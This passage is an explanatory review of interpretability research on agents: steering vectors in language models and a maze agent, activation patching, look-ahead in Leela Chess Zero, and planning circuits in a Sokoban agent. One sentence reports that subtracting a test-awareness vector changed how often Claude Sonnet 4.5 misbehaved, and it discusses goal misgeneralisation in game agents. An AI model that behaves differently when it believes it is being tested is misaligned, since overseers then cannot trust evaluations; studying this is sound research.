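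Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without it. The vector barely affected the model's answers to unrelated factual questions. Single-word vectors for other topics had a smaller effect. They made continuations relevant to the chosen topic 5 to 20% more often, except for the "art" vector, which did not produce this gain.

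Turner and colleagues also had models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Disfluency measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower scores are better.

| Model and direction | Success without steering | Success with steering | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
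| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.38 | 20.95 |
| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.09 | 15.2 |

In every row, steering helped but made the text worse. Even at best, a third of the reviews did not change sentiment. The gains were smaller on a test of toxic language, where the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3. Steering did better than prompting on OPT, but Turner and colleagues give no prompting result for LLaMA-3 on these two tasks, so it's hard to know whether the advantage holds for the better model. They publish examples of vectors that failed, and did not test how steering affects reasoning.

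One weakness of the method is that a vector from two short prompts also includes any unintended differences between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers, and add the result at every position after the user's prompt. Averaging keeps the difference that the pairs share, while accidental differences tend to cancel out.

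More recent evidence on reliability is mixed. Steering has had varying success in Mamba and RWKV. Subtracting the test-awareness vector clearly changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody knows how often the model would misbehave if it actually mistook the test for ordinary use, so the resulting misbehaviour rate of 8% cannot be checked against a correct figure. In the maze, researchers can make this check by removing the cheese and seeing whether the agent behaves as it does with the cheese vector subtracted.

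### A villager mistaken for a tree

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, tried similar methods on VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. VPT has 250 million weights, far more than the maze agent, and combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play and was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, so any habit it has could come from either stage.

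Making the pickaxe takes VPT 3 to 10 minutes, but its memory covers only the last 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues found that it attended mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier ones, such as the moment it finished a tool. They suggest that these key frames help it track its stage in the task. When they erased its memory at every step, it could barely chop one log.

VPT starts a game by chopping down a tree. Jucys and colleagues suspected that it recognised trees by superficial features, so they replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible barriers to keep him under the leaves. In roughly 30% of episodes VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. In one episode it then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping, although the inventory was empty.

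Jucys and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, but it may be a simpler mistake. The CoinRun agent ran past a coin in plain view, whereas VPT seems to have kept its usual goal, wood, and misidentified the villager. The inventory check fits this reading, as does a visualisation of one layer that showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. Jucys and colleagues are cautious about generalising because they studied a single trained network, and the same training with a different random start might produce an agent that leaves the villager alone.

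Steering VPT only partly worked. Researchers took the activations for a view of a tree, subtracted those for an empty field, and added three times the difference to an early transformer layer. VPT then punched the air with no tree in sight. When they reversed the sign, it did not punch a tree right in front of it. But the edit that made it punch also left it unable to do things it could do before. Researchers have since steered robot policies using features they had identified beforehand.

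Another experiment helps explain why edits sometimes do nothing. Jucys and colleagues recorded one 15-second episode and, for each frame, switched off 8,192 attention outputs one at a time. These changes made a difference only when VPT's probability of attacking was not close to 0% or 100%. An influence can therefore be present in a network but not change behaviour until the agent's possible actions have similar probabilities.

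### Is a steerable direction a goal?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze agent pursues several goals depending on the context, and that they found representations of one of them. "Goal representation" could mean a record of where the cheese is, or whatever makes the agent go there once the network has that record. Most of their evidence concerns the record. Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the agent without removing its tendency to go to cheese. Similarly, deleting the buzzsaw feature made Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws rather than indifferent to them.

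The asymmetries also fit this reading. Adding the cheese vector should strengthen the agent's pursuit of cheese if the vector represents an appetite, but it gives the later layers no new information if the vector represents "there is cheese here". The top-right vector might likewise mean "there is a way through to the far corner". Adding it would then signal a path that the maze lacks, while subtracting it would remove nothing, because no such path was there. Mini and colleagues prefer the hypothesis that the top-right vector raises the priority of going to the corner. They could be right if that priority cannot fall below some minimum, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

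One could test these two explanations by training a probe to read the position of the cheese from a later layer, then subtracting the cheese vector and running the probe again. If the probe can still read the position but the agent ignores the cheese, the vector acts on something closer to a goal. If the probe can no longer read the position, the vector works by hiding the cheese.

The idea of competing influences has better support. The pull of the cheese weakens with distance, the corner attracts the agent even when there is no cheese, and researchers can change the two pulls separately or together. "Several goals" and "one policy with two attractions of varying strength" may describe the same thing. Either is more accurate than saying the agent learned the wrong goal, which is hard to reconcile with its reaching the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes.

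Still, when researchers edited channel 55 to mark a new position, the agent often found its way there through the maze, so the rest of the network must use the marked position as a destination and not just as a perceptual cue. Turner and colleagues speculate that their vectors similarly change a language model's active "mixture of goals and priorities". The wedding vector's effect doesn't establish this, because a prompt about weddings would also make the model talk about weddings. A closer equivalent of the maze test would be to give the steered model a task in which it can bring up weddings only by working around an obstacle, and check whether it does.

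## Activation patching in transformer agents

Mini and colleagues used activation patching to test whether certain channels of the maze agent carried the position of the cheese. Researchers mostly use the method on language models, which are transformers, so it is easiest to apply to agents that are also transformers. The most detailed results come from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network processes the squares of the board much as a language model processes the words of a sentence.

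### How activation patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with an example. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which parts of the model produce that answer.

1. Choose a second prompt that is similar but has a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to replace, for example the output of one layer at one word.
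3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. The later layers then continue as normal.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for every other place of interest in the network.

A large shift means the replaced activations carried something that differs between the two prompts. Whatever the prompts share stays the same, including the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would reveal where the model tracks the language, but would probably miss the parts that look up the city. Ablation, which sets activations to zero or their average, is less specific because it removes everything they carried.

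The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose an agent jumps only if one component detects a gap and another detects ground beyond it. Noising, which copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean one, finds both components because corrupting either one stops the jump. Denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, finds neither when the researcher patches one at a time, because the other remains wrong. If either component were enough for a jump, denoising would find both and noising one at a time would find neither. Noising thus tests whether activations are necessary, and denoising tests whether they are sufficient. Backup components complicate both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a language model in which other parts made up for about 70% of a component's lost contribution, so the measured effect was much smaller than the original contribution.

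*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of corruption and measure can change the conclusions. It recommends corrupting the input by swapping in similar words, and gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions make the model behave abnormally.

### A decision transformer

Bloom and Colognese made an early attempt to use language-model tools on an agent, in this case a decision transformer. Bloom trained it on recordings of a PPO agent in a small gridworld with randomly moving obstacles. The transformer had one layer and two attention heads, the units that move information between positions. He removed the normalisation steps to split the preference for "forward" over "right" into a sum of contributions from each part of the model.

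When Bloom then ablated one head, the agent entered the goal from above even when the requested reward was −1, although reaching the goal earns a positive reward. Ablating the other head made it walk into obstacles despite a requested reward of 0.9. The input weights also explained why early versions of the agent avoided both obstacles and the goal. The input encoded an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, so an obstacle registered as three quarters of a goal.

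Bloom considered this a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The agent was also a poor choice for studying planning because it mostly reacted to whatever was in front of it.

### How Leela reads the board and learns

Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2 Small. Without search, a slightly smaller version has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

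The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. Attention can move information between any two squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve, which would tell the researchers where to patch.

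Like AlphaZero's, Leela's policy learns to copy a search and not directly from reward. For each position, its target is the share of visits that the search gave to each move:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(m) = \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')}$$

If the search explored a knight move 600 times out of 800, the target for that move is 75%. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's searches, which makes its training even closer to imitation.

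The target contains only the final counts, not the lines the search examined, so Leela had no worked examples of look-ahead to copy. But a network that can do some look-ahead itself can predict the result of a search more easily, so training still favours look-ahead.

### Hard puzzles and subtle corruptions

In many positions, a good player can choose a move without calculating. To find positions that require more, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the "third move" is the player's second turn. They then kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

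- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

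For patching, each puzzle also needs a corrupted version. An algorithm generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that lowered the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but barely affected the small network's assessment of that move. It rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these might have lowered the probability only by making another move more attractive. From the remaining candidates, it chose the one that altered the small network's preferences least. In the example, the chosen change is on square h6.

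### From a future square to the present move

Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In early layers, the corrupted square had the largest effect because the inputs differed only there. In late layers, the landing square of the first move had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move stood out, even though no piece would move there until then.

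Patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of $\ln 1 = 0$, so the new log odds are −1.88. The odds are then $e^{-1.88} = 0.153$, and the probability is

$$p = \frac{0.153}{1 + 0.153} = 0.13$$

or 13%. The same fall would take a move from 90% to 58%, or from 10% to 1.7%. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against measuring patching effects in probabilities for this reason, since the same change inside the network can look large or small depending on the starting point.

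As a demanding baseline, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the two landing squares. This effect averaged 0.55 across puzzles, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

The result shows that the model stores important information on the square, but this information could be simpler than "the rook will go here". It could be a general sign that the square is near an exposed king, for example. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for how information from this square reaches the first move. When they patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Its attention pattern is a 64 × 64 table of weights that specify how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of these 4,096 weights carried information from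 the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square.

Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together typically had a much smaller effect. One of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights can therefore determine whether Leela finds the move, although it matters less in most puzzles.

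Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues tested this by blocking information leaving that square through the heads for the relevant piece, while keeping the connection that represents the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

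Finally, they trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It receives the landing square $t_1$ of the first move and scores every square $y$ as the landing square $t_3$ of the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1}\right)$$

$h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices that the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles raises the accuracy, since they all have a forced line that Leela solves. The comparison with a random network also doesn't rule out that the probe works out some of the answer itself from simpler features of the trained network, such as which squares a rook attacks. The probe result is convincing mainly in combination with the interventions, which show that information from the same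 square affects the choice of move.

### A bias towards sacrifices

The filter raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This usually means that the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues found noticeably weaker effects in the other 17%. In those puzzles, removing the one weight in L12H12 even mattered less than removing all the others, so the head may have a different function there.

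In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land. A label such as 112 means the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
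| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The player captures the piece with which the opponent replied | Weak |

L12H12 was most important in the 112 puzzles, especially those that ended in checkmate. In the other two groups, no single head had a strong effect. The clear route from a future move to the present move is therefore best documented for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and these results do not estimate how often it does so in ordinary games.

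### Longer and alternative lines

Cruz also extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square mattered in most groups of longer puzzles, most clearly when the opponent's fourth move had captured the piece that made the third. The same pattern had made the third move important, and L12H12 again carried some of the information. This is some evidence that the network reuses one mechanism rather than applying a separate rule for each distance. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and probes predicted the move only slightly better than probes on a random network did.

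The opponent's moves are harder to explain. Probes could predict them quite accurately, but patching the squares the opponent moved to had little direct effect when those squares differed from the player's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the best reply does not make the player's first move any worse.

To look for evidence that Leela also considers a second line of play, Cruz searched more than 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and each move led to a fairly predictable continuation. Only 609 positions met these criteria. In these positions, corrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

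Cruz's conclusion that the network considers several lines seems right, but the patching result is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If moves A and B both start at 50% and the patch lowers B's score by 1, A rises to 73% even though its own score is unchanged. Two separate look-ahead computations, each supporting its own first move, would produce the same result.

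A newer Leela network seems to work largely in this way. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated its layers with sparse combinations of learned features. For each of the two most probable moves, they selected the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, the two sets shared only 7.05% of their combined features, and 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. In those confident positions, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%.

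These results do not show a full search. Leela represents parts of more than one line, and its output layer chooses between moves, but the results do not show that the network assigns each line a value and chooses by comparing these values. Jenner and colleagues did not test for such comparisons and do not claim to have found the exact algorithm. Cruz also acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

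### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solves, but researchers can use the logit lens to study its failures. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final layer's total goes to the output head. The logit lens sends an earlier total to the same head, which shows what the model would answer if the remaining layers added nothing. This is more informative for Leela than for a maze agent, because each chess move has a specific meaning in the position.

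Leela needs a modified version, because it normalises the total after every addition:

$$h_\ell = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the total after step $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is an attention or feed-forward step, and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. To stop the network after a chosen layer, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set $f_\ell$ to zero in all later steps but kept the normalisation. They then had the resulting policies play whole games. Stopping after layer 10 gave a rating of 1082, stopping after layer 13 gave 1670, and the full network reached 2268. The last layers therefore greatly improve Leela's overall play.

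In some puzzles, Leela's later layers turn away from a winning move that an earlier layer favored. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the output. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles under the same criteria, so there were more than a third as many forgotten puzzles as solved ones. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

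A middle layer might sometimes find the winning move by luck. Early layers tend to prefer captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions are captures. But 63.4% of the solutions were still the top choice just before the final feed-forward step, which is too late for an early preference for captures to be a likely explanation. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles:

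- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect.
- Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The same mechanism is clearly at work in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues say it operates normally, though it may be somewhat weaker. They attribute the interventions' smaller effects to the winning move's lower starting probability, but that explanation is incomplete because log odds have no lower limit. The lower probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because probes on a random network did worse on these puzzles too.

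### Does a preference for safety override look-ahead?

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe play. To measure this, they used Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety, which McGrath and colleagues had used in their probes of AlphaZero. For each layer they calculated the average change in a concept that its preferred moves would produce:

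$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$ and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the concept after that move. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 40. A layer that gives the quiet move 75% and the sacrifice 25% scores 15 − 10 = 5. With the probabilities reversed, it scores 5 − 30 = −25. In Leela, later layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

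To test whether this tendency caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network. They calculated which direction in the activations would most increase how strongly the final policy responds to the opponent's threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and subtracted it at layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, while subtracting random directions had much less effect.

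This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is less clear that the edit works by letting an already computed solution reach the output. Most forgotten solutions are checks or captures, so making Leela more aggressive would produce some right answers even without look-ahead. In the general set, the edit recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Having found the solution in an earlier layer therefore seems to help, but part of the gain probably comes from aggression alone. One could separate the two effects by removing the L12H12 weight while steering and counting how many of the recovered puzzles Leela then fails to solve.

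Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether training had taught Leela to choose the quiet moves by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target would have favoured that move if these positions had come up. Leela more likely learned a preference for safe moves that works in most games and carries over to rare positions where it fails. Other researchers have reported similar overrides in language models.

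Lin and colleagues describe a comparable failure in the newer network. White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but Leela gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects that pawn had nearly the same effect. They conclude that Leela overvalued defence in this position. The pawn clearly influences Leela's choice, but this explanation is less certain. To test part of it, they copied a feature for an enemy threat to another square, and the probability of the pawn capture fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%.

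## A Sokoban agent studied by behaviour, probes and weights

Unlike Leela, an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban had no search algorithm to imitate, so it is a cleaner test of whether reward alone can teach a network to plan. Researchers have studied its behaviour, probed its activations and traced much of its planning to particular weights.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers usually use levels from a collection called Boxoban, each with four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area inside an outer wall. The medium and hard levels are ones that earlier trained agents failed to solve.

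Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network with no built-in planning machinery could learn to plan in such games. They called their design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory keeps the layout of the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the agent's memory carries over from one move to the next.

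After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and a value iteration network, whose design mirrors a planning algorithm, solved 56%.

Taufeeque and colleagues later trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for 2 billion steps. Its reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking one off, and -0.1 for every step. Most of the detailed results are about this network.

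### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. DRC(3,3) generalised well. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra thinking time by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept processing the same image. The success rate on medium levels rose by about 5%. A recurrent network whose memory did not preserve the board's layout showed no improvement. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16.

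The agent solved some levels with six thinking steps but not without them. On these levels, without the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. With the extra time, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. The thinking steps therefore seem to prevent greedy pushes that block the rest of the level.

We would expect this of an agent that plans, but it doesn't prove that the network contains a plan. Any recurrent network whose activations need a few steps to settle might also benefit from a delay.

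### Walking in circles

Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that training encourages this habit because it gives the network time to compute before an irreversible push, even though each wasted step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent 30 steps or more on the same path it would have taken after the cycle.

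In another experiment, they retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving. As this penalty shrank, the retrained agents stood still more, but the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. This would be hard to explain if the cycles were mostly accidents.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe most cycles as deliberate. The evidence supports this if "deliberate" means that training favoured the behaviour, but the network may not represent that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a baseline that always predicted a cycle.

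### Probes for future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately. For every square of the board, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never".

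Bush and colleagues could label the squares only after an episode had ended, because the correct labels depend on what the agent does later. Probes given the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square predicted both properties far better than probes given the raw image. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions. The network therefore seems to store information about a future push at the square where it will happen, much as Leela stores information about a future move at its landing square.

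The probes' answers for all squares form a map of arrows, which usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the maps became steadily more accurate. The agent's represented plan therefore improves during the delay, which gives a more specific explanation of why thinking time helps. They also tested networks saved during the first 50 million steps of training and found that the agent started to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its future moves well.

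Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels and tested how often editing the activations changed the agent's action as intended. Let $p$ be the probe's direction for "push this box up" and $h$ the activations at the box's square. The edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p^{\top}h)$$

If the probe's score $p^{\top}h$ is 4 and the target score $\alpha$ is 30, the edit adds just enough of the direction to raise the score to 30. If the score is already above 30, the edit does nothing.

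| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if at least one of the alternative directions works without causing an obvious deadlock. This is a fairer test of the probe in one way, because an agent that avoids pushing a box into a corner may still be following a plan. But it also allows several attempts, so the average better shows how reliably a single chosen edit works.

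The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on it work less often, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to causal effect in this network. A separate box probe does well on both measures and predicts at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether edits could change the agent's entire route. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate movement direction to the start of the long one. They repeated the "never" edit at every step. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

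In levels where the agent had to walk the long way, 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts succeeded, depending on the layer edited. When it had to push a box the long way, 56.2% to 80.6% succeeded. Edits using random directions of similar size succeeded in 4.1% to 33.7% of cases, though these rates varied greatly between random probes.

Edits to the agent's own direction worked much better here than in the experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, probably mostly because the levels differed. Bush and colleagues tested these edits on a walk to the part of the level that contained the boxes, so no planned push conflicted with them. On hard levels, the agent's steps often depend on which box it is about to push, and an edit that leaves the box's planned route unchanged may have little effect. Bush and colleagues also edited several squares repeatedly, which gave the network less opportunity to restore its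 original plan.

Both experiments support the claim that the agent has a plan in the sense defined earlier, but neither shows how the network constructs the plan.

### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, were able to read the hidden state of DRC(3,3) without probes. The hidden state has 32 channels in each of three layers, or 96 in total, and each channel has one value for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and could describe most of them.

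| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movement in several directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

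The 59 channels in the first three rows are called path channels. If a channel for "box right" is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Training a sparse autoencoder on this network revealed no interpretable features beyond those visible in individual channels.

Some path channels represent roughly the next ten steps, and others represent pushes 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. For example, if one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, so the later push stays in a long-term channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the later push is copied into the short-term "down" channel.

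### How the weights build a plan

Much of the network's activity comes from convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. Taufeeque and colleagues simplified the update of each layer to

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

Here $h$ is the new hidden state, $\mu$ is a constant, and $o$, $i$ and $j$ are gates that combine the image, the layer below and the same layer's previous state. The approximation replaces the layer's separate memory cell with its average. Making this replacement in the real network at the start of every step lowered its performance by about 21%, so the simplified formula leaves out something useful. Replacing any one of the three gates with its average stopped the agent from solving any level.

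The part of the network that reads the image is linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights together into a single kernel for each path channel and see which objects activate it. The plan's forward paths start at the boxes and the agent, and its backward paths start at the targets.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these paths. A forward kernel for "right" copies activation from a square to its right-hand neighbour, and a backward kernel copies it to the left. Weaker kernels transfer activation between channels for different directions, which produces turns. Because the forward and backward kernels are stronger, paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

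The kernels contain part of a transition model, a representation of how an action changes the environment. For example, the forward kernel for "right" encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square. Nobody gave the agent this model, but it was useful for earning reward.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which weakens a blocked path and lets an alternative replace it. When several directions remain active at the same square, inhibitory connections between the short-term channels suppress all but the strongest, a step Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all.

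To turn the plan into a move, the agent-movement channels copy the planned pushes, shifted to the square where the agent must stand, and find a route from the agent to the box. A separate group of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square, and four more channels spread it over the whole board for the output layers.

### Two equal routes on a small grid

A simplified example helps show how these pieces fit together. The numbers and rules below are invented and are not measurements from the network.

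Suppose a 3 × 3 area has a box in the top left corner, a target in the bottom right corner and a wall in the centre. The agent can push the box from open floor above and to the left of the area. The box can reach the target in four pushes by going either right, right, down, down or down, down, right, right.

Suppose that the box activates "right" at 0.40 and "down" at 0.42 on its own square. The target activates the two pushes that would bring a box onto it, each at 0.40. The extension kernels then copy 80% of each value to the next square in a straight line:

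| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Box: right 0.40, down 0.42 | Right 0.32 | Down 0.32 |
| Middle row | Down 0.34 | Wall | Down 0.40 |
| Bottom row | Right 0.32 | Right 0.40 | Target |

On the upper route, the value in the middle column came forwards from the box and the one in the top right corner came backwards from the target. Together they now complete the route, as do the corresponding values on the lower route. The network needs only one extension because it builds each route from both ends.

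Next, the two directions compete at the box. Let each new value be twice the old one minus the value of its rival, limited to between 0 and 1:

| Round | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The difference triples in each of the first three rounds, so a small initial advantage is enough to settle the choice. With "right" at zero on the box's square, the upper route loses its support from that end and fades.

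Now suppose a wall in the bottom left corner blocks the lower route and sets "down" to −0.80 at that corner. Copying 80% of this back to the square above adds −0.64, which lowers its value from 0.34 to −0.30. Copying 80% of −0.30 to the box's square adds −0.24, which lowers "down" there from 0.42 to 0.18. "Right" is still at 0.40, so it now wins in the first round.

The real network behaves similarly on a level with two equally good routes. Both appear in the path channels by the first step, with "down" and "right" about equally active at the box. The network soon settles on "down" because that direction's connections to itself are slightly stronger. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

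### Testing the account

If the path channels store the plan, preventing them from storing information should reduce the agent's performance more than doing the same to other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the previous values of a group of channels and let the network recompute them from the current image. The channels could still respond to the board but could not carry a plan from one step to the next.

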